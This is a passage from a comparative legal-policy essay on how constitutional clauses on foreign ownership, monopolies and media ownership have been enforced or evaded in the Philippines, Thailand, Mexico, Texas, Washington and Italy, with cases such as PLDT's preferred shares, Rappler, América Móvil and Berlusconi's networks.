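The Court also held that Section 11 is self-executing. It relied on the presumption in *Manila Prince Hotel v. GSIS* (1997) that constitutional provisions need no statute unless they expressly call for one. Without that presumption, a legislature could nullify a provision by doing nothing. The presumption doesn't help opponents of political dynasties because their clause expressly calls for a law. Carpio pointed to decades of cases in which courts had voided land sales to foreigners without any enabling law. However, one of the decisions he quoted held that judges could void the sale but not decide what should happen to the land.

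Gamboa's remedy also depended on ordinary statutes, although the constitutional clause needed none to define the limit. The Court ordered the SEC to apply the new definition to PLDT and, if it found a violation, to impose "the appropriate sanctions under the law". The SEC could do this because the corporation code required it to reject companies that broke constitutional ownership limits, a securities law let it revoke registrations, and companies already had to file annual ownership reports. Carpio took his figures on PLDT from one of those reports.

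### PLDT's new shares

The law firm Clifford Chance warned in *Ruling creates uncertainty for foreign investors in the Philippines* (2011) that the decision could be disastrous for foreign investors. If PLDT had complied by reducing foreigners' stake in its common shares to 40 percent, foreigners would have had to sell more than a third of their holdings, worth billions of dollars.

PLDT found a much cheaper way in October 2012, when it created 150 million voting preferred shares and sold them all to a company owned by its employees' pension fund. PLDT's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) give the price as one peso each, or 150 million pesos (about $3.6 million at the time). The new shares carried 41 percent of all votes. At that year's peak market price, the same number of common shares would have cost almost 400 billion pesos. Because the pension fund counted as Filipino, the foreign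 share of the vote fell from 64 to 34 percent without any foreigner having to sell shares.

| Foreign ownership of PLDT | 2011 | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common shares | 64.2% | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| All voting shares | 64.2% | 34.5% | 30.2% |

These percentages come from Carpio's *Dissenting Opinion, G.R. No. 207246* (2017), where he called the new shares a "farce". His strongest evidence concerned who votes them. PLDT's board appoints the pension fund's five trustees, two of whom are PLDT directors and a third a senior executive. When the fund bought the shares, the common shareholders had elected PLDT's directors, and foreigners held most of the common shares. The same people kept running the company afterward. The new shares also earned only 6.5 centavos each a year, while PLDT declared dividends ranging from 26 to 69 pesos a share on common shares between 2013 and 2016.

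Voting power did change. First Pacific and its Philippine affiliates own about 26 percent of the common stock but now cast only 15 percent of the votes, and the Japanese group NTT has 20 percent of the stock and 12 percent of the votes. But a shareholder who wanted to replace the board would start with 41 percent of the votes in the hands of trustees whom that board had appointed. The trustees have duties to the fund's members and could in principle vote against management, but the change probably strengthened the existing directors more than it strengthened Filipino shareholders. The fall in foreigners' common holdings is also weak evidence of a real transfer, since PLDT issued 27.7 million new common shares in October 2011 to buy a rival from a Filipino conglomerate, JG Summit, and would have done so anyway. An owner of data centers could respond to a similar ownership test by giving votes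 to a fund whose trustees its own board appoints.

Lawyers challenged the SEC's new guidelines, which required Filipinos to own 60 percent of a company's total voting shares and 60 percent of all its shares. Jose Roy, the lead petitioner, wanted the 60 percent rule applied to each class of shares separately, as a passage in the 2012 resolution had suggested. PLDT would have failed that test because foreigners still held most of its common stock. The Court rejected the challenge in *Roy vs Herbosa* (Caguioa, 2016), which treated the guidelines as faithful to *Gamboa* and accepted the companies' argument that Roy's reading would be costly. By a shareholder association's count, foreigners in just five companies would have had to sell more than 158 billion pesos' worth of stock.

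The Court also denied Roy standing. It had let Gamboa sue partly because the issue was of "transcendental importance" to the public. Roy made the same argument, but the Court said it did not excuse his lack of a direct injury. One difference is that Gamboa owned PLDT shares, while Roy claimed only that his law firm was a PLDT "subscriber".

Nobody had yet decided whether PLDT complied. In *Roy vs. Herbosa* (Caguioa, 2017), the Supreme Court of the Philippines, voting 8 to 5 on reconsideration, called the question of who controlled the pension fund a factual matter for the SEC to determine first. The Court had ordered the SEC to examine PLDT almost six years earlier. In a later suit by another PLDT shareholder, the Court recalled that in *Gamboa* it had refused to rule on whether foreigners effectively controlled the company. The rule was clear enough that PLDT changed its share structure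 without any official finding about control.

### Congress narrows "public utility"

Congress later removed telephone companies from the rule without amending the constitution. The constitution doesn't define "public utility", and Congress of the Philippines' *Republic Act No. 11659* (2022) limited the term to electricity distribution and transmission, petroleum pipelines, water and sewerage pipelines, seaports, and public utility vehicles such as buses and jeepneys. Telecommunications, airlines, railways, airports and toll roads became "public services", which foreigners may own outright, subject to some safeguards. For instance, foreign state-owned companies may not invest in utilities or critical infrastructure, and other foreigners may own more than half of a telecommunications network only if their home country gives Filipinos similar rights.

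The law's supporters wanted more investment and competition in industries that a few local groups dominated. NDV Law's *A Legal Explainer on Republic Act No. 11659* describes the old limits as barriers that held back the modernization of essential services. On this argument, the ownership rule, which was meant to prevent foreign control, had helped concentrate control at home by shutting out well-funded competitors.

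Opponents challenged the new law in the Supreme Court. Cagahastian's *It Says Here* reports that a consumer group, the United Filipino Consumers and Commuters, was behind one petition, and that its leader and two lawyers argued that Congress had in effect revised the constitution by redefining one of its terms. The Philippine Star's *Public interest first* (2022) dates a consumer group's petition to October of that year and questions whether Congress had authority to decide what a public utility is, since Section 11 doesn't grant it. In *JG Summit Holdings v. Court of Appeals* (2003), the Court had observed that a legislature cannot turn a business into a public utility just by declaring it one. By the same logic, Congress shouldn't be able to declare that a telephone company has stopped being one. In 2011, both the Court and PLDT's opponents assumed that PLDT was a utility.

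The government's better argument is that industries change. The act reserves the term "public utility" for networks that are natural monopolies, where one supplier can provide the service more cheaply than several, and mobile phone companies now compete. This is a reasonable policy, but it leaves the constitutional limit much weaker than it looks. Congress defined public utilities without express permission when it wanted to remove a restriction, yet for 39 years it did not define political dynasties, although it had express permission to do so.

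PLDT has kept its voting preferred shares anyway. Its accounts for September 2025 show the three main shareholder groups with the same reduced voting power as in 2012. The company may be cautious about relying on a contested statute, or its directors may want to keep the votes.

### The oil companies

Section 19 of the same article directs the State to "regulate or prohibit monopolies when the public interest so requires" and forbids combinations in restraint of trade and unfair competition. It contains no percentage and doesn't define its terms, but it was enough for a court to strike down a major economic law in 1997.

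Congress had passed Republic Act No. 8180 in 1996 to end price controls on fuel. Three companies, Petron, Shell and Caltex, owned all the country's refineries. Senator Francisco Tatad and several House members argued that the law protected these companies from the competition it was supposed to create. In *Tatad vs. The Secretary of the Department of Energy* (Puno, 1997), the Supreme Court agreed that three provisions worked against newcomers:

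- The law taxed imported crude oil at 3 percent and imported refined products at 7 percent, according to Philippine Constitutional Law Digests' *Tatad v. Executive Secretary* (2012). Companies with refineries paid the lower rate. A newcomer had to pay the higher one or build a refinery.
- Every importer had to keep a minimum stock of fuel, which was harder for companies without storage tanks.
- A ban on predatory pricing stopped companies from selling at prices unreasonably below the industry's average cost. The three refiners largely determined that average, so the ban threatened newcomers whose only way to win customers was to charge less.

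The Court struck down the whole act because it considered these provisions essential to the rest. The judges had a government act to void, and they could measure its effects on competition without deciding how many oil companies the country should have.

Congress replaced the law in about three months. Republic Act No. 8479 of February 1998 set a single 3 percent tariff, dropped the stock requirement, and narrowed the definition of predatory pricing to sales below the seller's own variable cost for the purpose of destroying competition. New importers entered and took a substantial share of the market. *Tatad* is therefore a clear case of an undefined constitutional clause leading to a better statute, partly because Congress wanted deregulation and could get it only by fixing the defects.

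Attempts to use the clause for more than this failed. Enrique Garcia, one of the *Tatad* petitioners, challenged the timing of full deregulation under the new act and lost in *Garcia vs. Corona* (Ynares-Santiago, 1999). He then argued that the three large companies still acted as an oligopoly and that the government should control prices. The Supreme Court of the Philippines ruled against him again in 2009, reasoning that Section 19 doesn't prohibit monopolies outright and that the political branches decide what the public interest requires and whether to regulate or prohibit monopolies. Garcia could do very little with the clause without a government act that favored the incumbents. The Philippines did not pass a general competition law, with an agency to investigate and fine companies, until 2015, 28 years after the constitution.

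### Selective enforcement

The most serious objection to rules that officials can apply immediately is that officials can also apply them selectively. The Philippines has an even stricter ownership limit for the press than for utilities. Article XVI, Section 11 requires mass media companies to be wholly owned and managed by Filipino citizens.

In January 2018 the SEC revoked the registration of Rappler, a news site known for its reporting on killings in President Duterte's war on drugs. Its parent company had sold Philippine depositary receipts to the Omidyar Network, an American investment firm. These securities pass on the financial returns from shares without giving the holder the shares. The SEC pointed to a clause that required Rappler to get approval from two-thirds of the receipt holders before changing its corporate charter in ways that harmed them. The SEC considered this a form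 of foreign control, which the constitution prohibits. Officials denied that the case had anything to do with press freedom.

The SEC's legal argument had some basis. The country's two largest broadcasters had also raised money through depositary receipts available to foreigners, but the SEC could say that theirs lacked a comparable veto. However, the government's solicitor general had asked for the investigation, and Duterte had attacked Rappler in his July 2017 address to Congress as "fully owned by Americans". The SEC also treated Rappler more harshly than PLDT. Its 2013 guidelines gave companies that exceeded the foreign limit a year to comply, while it ordered Rappler to close over a contract clause that the parties could have deleted.

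Omidyar donated its receipts to Rappler's Filipino managers a few weeks later. The Court of Appeals sent the case back so that the SEC could consider the donation, but the SEC reaffirmed the revocation in June 2022, two days before Duterte left office. In July 2024 the Court of Appeals voided that order and told the SEC to restore Rappler's registration, holding that the donation had cured the problem. Rappler kept publishing during the six and a half years it was under threat of closure.

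Thailand has a similar rule for politicians. Section 98(3) of its 2017 constitution bars anyone who owns or holds shares in a newspaper or other mass media business from running for the House of Representatives. The rule is meant to stop candidates from using their own media to win votes. Thais had in mind the case of iTV, a television station that Thaksin Shinawatra's family company took over shortly before he became prime minister in 2001. The station then dismissed journalists who had complained of interference in election coverage.

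The text sets no minimum holding, so a single share is enough. Thanathorn Juangroongruangkit, a businessman whose new party, Future Forward, came third in the 2019 election, had owned 675,000 shares in V-Luck Media, a magazine publisher. He said he had transferred them to his mother a month before registering as a candidate. The Constitutional Court didn't believe him, citing among other things the months he took to cash her check, and removed him from parliament by 7 votes to 2. V-Luck had stopped operating before the vote, but the court reasoned that it still counted as a media company because it had not been dissolved and could resume publishing.

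His party had meanwhile complained that dozens of government-side legislators also held shares in companies registered for media activities. The court accepted 32 of those cases. It had suspended Thanathorn but let these legislators keep working while it considered their cases, saying that the Election Commission had already investigated him and nobody had yet investigated them. In October 2020 the court ruled on these cases and similar ones against opposition members, and disqualified only Tanwarin Sukkhapisit, of the party that succeeded Future Forward. Many of the cleared legislators' companies had never published anything and had merely listed media among the purposes in their standard registration form, so some of the difference has an innocent explanation.

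Pita Limjaroenrat's case involved iTV, the station that had inspired the rule. His party, Move Forward, won the most seats in the May 2023 election, and he was its candidate for prime minister. He held 42,000 iTV shares, a tiny fraction of the company, and said he was managing them as executor of his father's estate. The station had been off the air since 2007. In July 2023 the Constitutional Court suspended him from parliament the same day that legislators blocked his second nomination for prime minister. Senators appointed under military rule had already defeated his first, so the share case was probably not decisive. In January 2024 the court cleared him by 8 votes to 1 because iTV was no longer in the media business, but by then another party's candidate had been prime minister for five months. That August the court dissolved Move Forward and banned Pita from politics for ten years over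 the party's campaign to amend the law against insulting the monarchy.

Letting private citizens start cases would not have prevented this, since private complainants started the cases against both Thanathorn and Pita. Exempting small stakes and giving owners a fixed period to sell would have done more. Pita's holding would have fallen below almost any threshold, and Thanathorn could have sold his shares once someone objected. But a period to sell also gives a determined owner time to find a friendly buyer, as PLDT did with its pension fund.

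## Anti-monopoly clauses in Mexico and the American states

Under the Philippine constitution, the State must act against monopolies when the public interest requires it, whereas Mexico has banned them outright since 1857. Article 28 of the 1917 constitution, which is still in force, repeated the ban on monopolies of any kind, except in a few fields such as coining money and the mail. It also required severe punishment for anyone who cornered necessities to raise prices.

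A 1983 amendment extended the ban to "monopolistic practices". According to the current text in the Mexican Supreme Court's *Artículo 28 Parte 1*, the ban applies on the terms and conditions set by law, which is close to "as may be defined by law" in the Philippine dynasty clause. But Mexico's Congress did pass laws, first a weak one and then a much stronger one, and it later added independent regulators. Mexico therefore allows a rough comparison of what the weak law, the stronger law and the regulators each achieved.

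### Mexico's statutes and regulators

The 1934 law on monopolies had little effect. It created no separate agency, and governments used it mainly to control prices. They also shielded domestic companies from imports and ran many large businesses themselves. The constitutional ban also did not stop the government from granting a monopoly. In 1990 it sold Telmex, the national telephone company, to a group led by the businessman Carlos Slim, with about six years of protection from competition in long-distance calls.

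Congress passed Mexico's first modern competition law in 1992, while the country was negotiating a free trade agreement with the United States and Canada. The law defined the forbidden practices and set up a commission inside the economy ministry to investigate companies and fine them. In 1997 the commission found that Telmex dominated five telephone markets, but Telmex delayed regulation for years with amparo suits. In 2011 the commission fined Slim's mobile company, Telcel, almost 12 billion pesos (about $1 billion). It withdrew the fine a year later in return for Telcel's promise to charge rivals less for connecting calls. América Móvil, the parent of both companies, still had about 70 percent of the country's fixed and mobile lines in 2013.

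In June of that year, Mexico amended Article 28 to create two regulators outside the executive branch. COFECE covered competition in general, and the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT) covered telephones, internet and broadcasting. IFT's *Reporte de evolución de planes y tarifas de servicios móviles 2024-2025* describes the institute as autonomous and independent in its decisions. The amendment also set a numerical threshold, which the original ban had lacked. Any company with more than half of the national telecommunications or broadcasting sector counted as "preponderant", and the IFT had to identify such companies within 180 days and impose special rules on them. Companies could still challenge the IFT through an amparo, but doing so could no longer suspend its orders while the case was pending.

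The IFT declared América Móvil preponderant in March 2014 and made it share its network with rivals on regulated terms. Congress went further that year and barred the company from charging rivals for calls to its customers. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that Congress had no power to do this, because the constitution gave the IFT the job of setting those rates.

IFT (2025) published these figures on América Móvil's market share shortly before the institute closed:

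| Service | Share, June 2013 | Share, December 2024 | Total lines in Mexico (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed telephone | 72% | 32% | 19.2 → 31.4 |
| Fixed internet | 73% | 39% | 11.8 → 29.0 |
| Mobile telephone | 69% | 55% | 104 → 152.5 |
| Mobile internet | 82% | 60% | 27.4 → 135.8 |

El Cronista's *Carlos Slim está en problemas* gives the same 55 percent for mobile lines and takes it from América Móvil, so the figure does not depend only on the IFT, which faced abolition and had reason to present its record well. According to the IFT, communications prices fell by a third between June 2013 and July 2024, while prices in general rose by two-thirds.

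The ban was in force throughout, and the modern statute had been in force for 20 years when the decline in the table began, so neither is enough to explain it. The regulator is the most obvious explanation, but other changes could also have contributed. The 2013 amendment also opened telecommunications fully to foreign owners, as the Philippines did nine years later, and AT&T bought two of the smaller mobile companies in 2015. The amendment also required a wholesale mobile network from which new companies could rent capacity. Companies that rent capacity had almost no mobile lines in 2013 and about 15 percent of them by 2024. The radio spectrum available for mobile services almost tripled.

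América Móvil faced the same regulator in both markets but lost about 40 percentage points of market share in fixed telephones and only 14 in mobile, which suggests that the regulator was only part of the cause. Cable television companies already had wires running into homes and could sell telephone and internet service over them, while a mobile rival had to build or rent a network. América Móvil's fixed-line share was also already falling before the reform, from about 80 percent a few years earlier. In mobile, its share of a growing market works out to about 72 million lines in 2013 and 84 million in 2024, which means that its rivals mostly won new customers.

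So the ban alone seems to have had no measurable effect on América Móvil. The independent regulator, with a numerical trigger and orders that took effect immediately, probably did help, though nobody can separate its effect from that of cable and AT&T. It had not ended anticompetitive conduct, however. In 2025 it sanctioned Telcel for rewarding the convenience store chain Oxxo for keeping competitors' SIM cards off its shelves between 2021 and 2024 (IFT, 2025).

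### The abolition of the regulators

By then the IFT was due to close. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador had proposed abolishing several autonomous agencies, which he considered expensive and redundant. The lower house approved the amendment by 332 votes to 119, after a late change that provided for a new competition authority (Cámara de Diputados, 2024). The final text, *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones* (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2024), was published on December 20, 2024, and left the ban on monopolies in place.

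COFECE's replacement is the National Antimonopoly Commission, which a July 2025 law placed under the Ministry of Economy (Baker McKenzie, *Mexico*). COFECE was outside the federal administration, but its successor is part of it (EY, *Reforms to the Federal Economic Competition Law*). Applicants for seats on COFECE had to pass an examination and then win a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Under the new law, the president names the five commissioners, and a simple majority of the senators present can confirm them (Diario Oficial de la Federación, *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones*, 2025). If the Senate rejects two nominees in a row for the same seat, the president fills it without the Senate's consent.

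The commissioners do have some protection. They serve seven years and cannot be reappointed, and the president can remove one only for a serious cause and with a Senate majority. The commission also inherited the IFT's power over preponderant companies, but can use it only with four of its five votes. Under the same law, however, the activities of the state's public companies are not monopolies, so the commission, which answers to a ministry, has no power over the businesses that the government runs.

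It is too early to say whether the new commission will be weaker in practice, because the IFT's market figures end before it was created. The regulators' constitutional status lasted eleven years. It was meant to protect them from an ordinary majority, but the governing coalition had enough votes to amend the constitution, which takes two-thirds of each house of Congress and a majority of the state legislatures.

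### Texas and exclusive franchises

The United States has no national equivalent of Article 28. Calabresi and Leibowitz (2013) recount that Thomas Jefferson and George Mason wanted an anti-monopoly clause in the federal Constitution but didn't get one. Two early states banned monopolies in their own constitutions, and others followed over the next century. The drafters of these bans were concerned with exclusive privileges granted by a government, like those English monarchs once granted. Calabresi and Leibowitz quote an early definition under which someone who refuses to share the right to sell his own produce has no monopoly "within the meaning of law".

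Under Article I, Section 26 of the Texas constitution, monopolies are "contrary to the genius of a free government" and "shall never be ...". The section doesn't define a monopoly or mention any penalty. Nevertheless, in *City of Brenham v. Becker* (1881), the Texas Commission of Appeals read it as leaving "no power in the state that can create a monopoly".

Six years later the same small city was back in court over its water supply. In August 1884 Brenham had given a company "the right and privilege" of supplying the city with water for 25 years and had agreed to rent 35 fire hydrants for $3,000 a year. By the following July the council had repealed its side of the agreement. The city refused to pay, and the company sued for seven months' rent and won before a jury.

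The Texas Supreme Court sided with the city on two grounds in *City of Brenham v. Brenham Water Co.* (1887). First, Justice Stayton held that Brenham's officers, who served one-year terms, could not bind their successors to a 25-year contract unless the legislature had clearly authorized it. That was enough to decide the case, but Stayton also concluded that Section 26 barred even the legislature from approving such a contract. He defined a monopoly as a grant of the exclusive right to buy, sell, make or use something, or to follow some occupation, even if the grant was temporary and covered only one town.

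No enabling law was necessary because the court only had to refuse to enforce a contract that a public body had made. The city was also using the clause as a defense against a company that wanted money. Still, the court could have ruled differently. Tennessee has an almost identical clause, and its supreme court had found no monopoly when a Memphis water company received the exclusive use of the streets. It reasoned that nobody has a natural right to dig up a street, so giving that privilege to one company takes nothing from anyone else. Stayton answered that the use of the streets was only a means to the exclusive sale of water.

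Texas courts kept to this rule. The Texas Supreme Court's *Ennis Waterworks v. City of Ennis* (1912) again denied a city the power to grant an exclusive franchise, after the company had argued that the Brenham decision went against most American authority. But there was an easy way around the rule. In 1898 the Fifth Circuit's *Bartholomew v. City of Austin*, a federal appeals decision, found no monopoly in a 25-year water privilege because the ordinance didn't say it was exclusive. (Brenham's ordinance hadn't said so either. Stayton had inferred it from the word "privilege" and from the fixed payments.)

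A ban can also come too late if the state has already granted exclusive rights. Louisiana's constitution of 1879 abolished the monopoly features of existing company charters, except those of railroads. But the U.S. Supreme Court held in *St. Tammany Waterworks v. New Orleans Waterworks* (1887) that a water company's exclusive right was a contract that the federal Constitution protected, even against a state constitution.

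### Private trusts

None of these decisions affected the large private combinations of the 1880s. Competing companies in oil, sugar and other industries handed their shares to a common board of trustees, which ran the companies as one business. These combinations had no grant for a court to strike down. Judges could refuse to enforce an agreement in restraint of trade, but this helped only if a member broke the agreement and the others sued.

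States therefore turned to statutes. Iowa passed the first state antitrust law in 1888, according to Hanley's *State Antimonopoly Enforcement Must Be a Guardian of American Democracy*, and Texas and several other states passed theirs in 1889. Schaller counts thirteen states with such laws by 1890, when Congress passed the Sherman Act, the first federal antitrust law. Texas had banned monopolies in its constitution since its years as an independent republic, more than half a century earlier, but its legislators still thought they needed a statute.

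Texas's antitrust laws had a much larger effect than Section 26, which had freed a small city from paying its hydrant rent. The laws set a penalty for each day of violation. Under them, Texas won more than $1.6 million from Waters-Pierce Oil, a company that Standard Oil controlled, and expelled it from the state. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 1909.

### Washington's clause

Texas's experience with trusts suggests that a constitutional clause works against monopolies that a government grants, but that stopping private ones takes a statute. Washington State's clause is a good test of this because it explicitly covers private parties. Article XII, Section 22 of the state's 1889 constitution begins, "Monopolies and trusts shall never be allowed in this state". It then forbids companies, partnerships and associations to combine to fix the price, limit the production or regulate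 the transportation of any product. It ends by requiring the legislature to "pass laws for the enforcement of this section by adequate penalties".

The first claimant under Section 22 was a warehouse company in the town of Pomeroy, which wanted the only railroad in the county to extend its track about 250 feet to a new grain warehouse. The company argued that the railroad was helping to create a monopoly by serving only the warehouses on its own land. It lost. In *Northwestern Warehouse Co. v. Oregon Railway & Navigation Co.* (1903), the Washington Supreme Court held that the drafters could not have thought Section 22 was self-executing, since they had told the legislature to pass laws for it. The company had only the rights that a railroad statute gave it, and the statute did not require anyone to build track.

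The clause did have some force as a defense. In 1929 the court used it to void an agreement under which door manufacturers sold all their exports through one company. But the court also read the clause narrowly. Washington, like most states, had a "fair trade" law that let a manufacturer fix the retail price of its branded goods, even in shops that had signed no contract. Two discounters objected that Section 22 forbids contracts "for the purpose of fixing the price". The Washington Supreme Court answered in *Sears v. Western Thrift Stores of Olympia, Inc.* (1941) that the framers were concerned with monopoly, and that fixing the price of one brand does no harm while other brands compete with it. The court upheld the law, although the state had passed it and it plainly kept prices up.

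Ten years later the same court used the clause against a private monopoly. Nearly all the doctors in King County, which includes Seattle, belonged to a medical society with about 950 members. Employers could buy prepaid medical care for their workers from the society's plan, which had about 80,000 subscribers. In 1946 unions, farm groups and consumer cooperatives founded a competitor, Group Health. The society refused to admit Group Health's doctors and discouraged its members from consulting with them. Most hospitals and specialty boards required membership in the society, so Group Health's doctors lost access to them.

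Washington's legislature had by then set criminal penalties for monopolies and allowed the state to revoke a company's charter, but no statute let an injured competitor sue for an injunction. The trial judge dismissed the case. In *Group Health Etc. v. King Co. Med. Soc.* (1951), the Washington Supreme Court reversed and ordered the medical society to stop. It agreed that Section 22 alone could not support a prosecution, but held that the section, which was "phrased in terms of command", gave everyone the right to carry on a trade free of such combinations. Anyone who violated that right could be sued like any other wrongdoer. The court also rejected the old idea that refusing to enforce a cartel's agreement is a sufficient remedy, because a cartel that enforces its own rules does harm without a court's help.

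The Group Health case is the clearest counterexample to the pattern, but the court had advantages it would lack in many other cases. It could borrow its standards from centuries of common law on restraint of trade. Group Health had proved a specific injury in a four-and-a-half-week trial. The remedy was only to stop excluding people, so nobody had to decide how large the society's plan should be. The court also required a combination of two or more organizations. A single company that had grown to dominate a market by itself would not have met that test, even though the section opens by banning monopolies.

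*Torts—Monopoly—Medical Services* (Hawkins, 1963) described Washington as a leading state for private suits against medical monopolies. By then Washington had passed a general antitrust statute, the Consumer Protection Act of 1961, 72 years after its constitution required the legislature to act.

Washington's courts have been more tolerant of a monopoly that a city created. Seattle gave large companies the exclusive right to haul construction waste, which put Josef Ventenbergs, a small hauler, out of that business. He sued under a different provision, which forbids the state to grant special privileges, and lost in the Washington Supreme Court's *Ventenbergs v. City of Seattle* (2008). *Garbage Monopolies Upheld By Court Despite Constitutional Ban*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, reports that the vote was 6 to 3 and that the majority treated garbage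 collection as a public function that the city had delegated.

The pattern holds for Texas but not for Washington, largely because the clauses are worded differently. The Texas clause only bans monopolies, and it was written when the word meant a grant, while Washington's names the private parties and the conduct it forbids. Mexico doesn't fit the pattern well either, since its ban failed to prevent the government's own grant to Telmex. Judges applied all three clauses most readily when they could simply void a contract or order someone to stop.

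### Attempts to revive the clauses

Capers and Day (2024) note that the U.S. Supreme Court has made the states immune from federal antitrust review, so the Sherman Act usually does not reach a monopoly created by a state legislature. Only an anti-monopoly clause in the state's constitution can still forbid it.

Boucek (2025), in *Reclaiming the Genius of a Free State, Tennessee's Forgotten Anti-Monopolies Clause*, argues that Tennessee's judges should strike down every government grant that meets the original definition of a monopoly, without weighing costs and benefits. He complains that they now uphold an exclusive privilege whenever the state offers a plausible reason for it, so they almost always allow what the clause forbids. Howell (2020), in *Enforcing a Wall of Separation Between Big Business and State*, also looks to state constitutions for protection. *Contesting State Capture*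 (2025) goes beyond monopoly clauses and proposes that state courts scrutinize more closely any law that private interests appear to have bought. This review would supplement the limits on lobbying and campaign money that reformers usually seek.

The main objection is that judges would end up making economic policy. Rodriguez (2026) writes in *The New Economic Liberties* that state courts have struck down occupational licensing and similar rules on creative but controversial grounds. Boucek's rule would at least be predictable, but it could deprive a town of a service that no company will build without some years of protection from competition. It would also apply to useful regulation. If a government licensed only a few companies to train the most powerful AI models, for safety reasons, it would be granting something very like an exclusive privilege.

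In 1992, Utah voters approved a constitutional clause that endorses free markets in order to promote "the dispersion of economic and political power". Utah courts held that the clause was not self-executing and then largely ignored it. In recent years, conservative groups have used it against progressive regulation, although its original supporters included people who worried about inequality and corporate power.

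Others would rather rely on legislators. The Regulatory Review's *Antitrust as Anti-Oligarch Policy* (2026) urges states to rebuild their competition statutes around clear rules, and argues that federal officials under President Trump have exploited the flexible standards in existing law. That fits the history of Texas, where the constitution's anti-monopoly language was ineffective for half a century, until a statute imposed daily fines. But this approach depends on a legislature willing to act.

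## Media ownership in Italy and Peru

Italy's constitution has no clause on monopolies in the press or television. Article 21 guarantees everyone the right to express their thoughts freely in speech, writing or any other medium, and the Constitutional Court derived from it a limit on how many national television networks one person may own. Between 1988 and 2002 the court told parliament three times to respect that limit. Peru's constitution explicitly bans such monopolies, and the ban covers private owners as well as the state, so a group of journalists there sued a newspaper company directly. Neither the Italian rulings nor the Peruvian lawsuit made an owner give up any holdings.

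### Three networks and one owner

In 1960 Italy's Constitutional Court upheld the monopoly of RAI, the public broadcaster. Frequencies were few and stations were expensive, so one or two companies would probably have come to control private television. By 1976 the Court thought there was room for private stations to broadcast locally, but it kept national television for RAI as long as no law prevented a private monopoly. On this reasoning, freedom of expression also protects the audience's need for several independent sources of information, and the legislature has to make sure that the audience gets them.

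Silvio Berlusconi, a Milan property developer, got around the restriction by sending the same tapes to local stations across the country, which played them at the same hour. By 1984 he had three national networks of this kind, Canale 5, Italia 1 and Rete 4. Magistrates in Rome, Turin and Pescara ordered them off the air that October. Within days the government of Bettino Craxi, a friend of Berlusconi's, issued a decree that let them resume, and in early 1985 parliament passed a law to the same effect, which was supposed to last only until it passed a general broadcasting law.

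Three years later there was still no general law. In judgment 826 of 1988, the Court tolerated the existing law because it was temporary, but warned that it would not do so for much longer. It also told parliament that the permanent law had to ensure pluralism, and that competition between RAI and a single dominant private owner would not amount to that.

Parliament responded in 1990 with a law that let one owner hold a quarter of the national networks, and no more than three. The government planned for 12 networks, so the limit was three, the number Berlusconi already had. Five ministers resigned over the law, including Sergio Mattarella, who later became Italy's president.

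The Court struck down that limit in judgment 420 of December 1994. Three networks were a third of those open to private companies, and the Court thought this gave one owner too great an advantage in resources, advertising and influence over opinion. Because a statute already set a number, the Court only needed to decide whether it was too high. But it let the existing networks continue until August 1996 at the latest so that parliament could write a new rule. Berlusconi, who had entered politics at the start of 1994, was prime minister when the Court ruled.

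In a referendum in June 1995, about 57 percent of voters chose to keep the rule that allowed one owner to have several networks. Berlusconi's channels had campaigned hard for that result, so the vote is poor evidence of what Italians would have thought after a fair debate. But it gave his supporters a reason to say that the public disagreed with the judges.

Parliament missed the August 1996 deadline and passed the new law in July 1997, under a center-left government led by Romano Prodi. The law lowered the limit to 20 percent of the national networks, which in practice meant two, so Rete 4 was now one too many. But an excess network could stay on the air if it also broadcast by satellite or cable, and had to give up its frequencies only when enough households had a dish or a cable connection. The law set no date for this and left a new regulator, AGCOM, to decide when enough households were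 connected.

In judgment 466 of November 2002, the Court held that a transition without a fixed end was unconstitutional. It set a binding deadline of December 31, 2003, a date AGCOM had already considered feasible. After that, any network over the limit could broadcast only by satellite or cable. Unlike the 1988 warning, the ruling did not require parliament to define anything further.

### The decree and the 2004 law

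Berlusconi had returned as prime minister in 2001. In early December 2003 his majority passed a broadcasting law that would have kept Rete 4 on the air, but President Carlo Azeglio Ciampi sent it back unsigned. With a week left before the deadline, the government issued a decree, effective immediately, that allowed the excess networks to continue while AGCOM studied the growth of digital television. Parliament then passed a revised version of the law. Ciampi, who could send a law back only once, signed it in May 2004.

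The new law, named after the communications minister Maurizio Gasparri, kept a 20 percent limit but applied it to all national channels, including digital ones, instead of just the old analogue networks. It also capped any company's share of revenue at 20 percent, but defined the sector so broadly, including newspapers, books, film and advertising, that the cap did not constrain Berlusconi's television company, Mediaset. The Philippine Congress similarly redefined "public utility" to exclude telephone companies.

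The law's defenders had a serious argument. The Court had based its limit on the scarcity of frequencies, and digital broadcasting fits several channels onto a frequency that used to carry one. If dozens of channels were about to appear, forcing Rete 4 off the air would take a popular channel from its viewers and jobs from its staff to fix a shortage that was ending anyway. Competition did grow, and the combined audience share of RAI and Mediaset fell from about 90 percent around 2000 to less than 75 percent by 2012.

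In 2004, however, this was still a forecast. The law treated digital television as established once the signal covered half the population, whether or not people had bought the decoder they needed to watch it, and few had. The European Commission also opened proceedings against Italy in 2006 because the law largely reserved the move to digital for companies that were already broadcasting, so they would control the new technology at first. Audience figures took about eight years to match the forecast. If someone bases a constitutional limit on scarcity, such as a scarcity of AI chips, the owner is likely to reply that the scarcity is about to end.

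### Centro Europa 7

Centro Europa 7, a company owned by Francesco Di Stefano, had a particular interest in what happened to Rete 4. In 1999 the communications ministry invited bids for the national licenses that the 1997 law called for. Centro Europa 7 came sixth and won a license, according to Open Society Justice Initiative's *Centro Europa 7 s.r.l. v. Italy*. Rete 4 did not win one but kept broadcasting under a temporary authorization. Centro Europa 7's license, dated July 28, 1999, entitled it to three frequencies covering 80 percent of the country, according to Inforrm's *Case law, Court of Human Rights, Centro Europa 7 Srl v Italy* (2012).

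The company got no frequencies. Its license depended on a national plan for redistributing them, which the authorities never carried out because the existing networks were still using the frequencies. If Rete 4 had moved to satellite at the end of 2003, as the Constitutional Court required, the ministry would have had frequencies to give Di Stefano. Instead, the decree and the 2004 law let the existing networks keep theirs.

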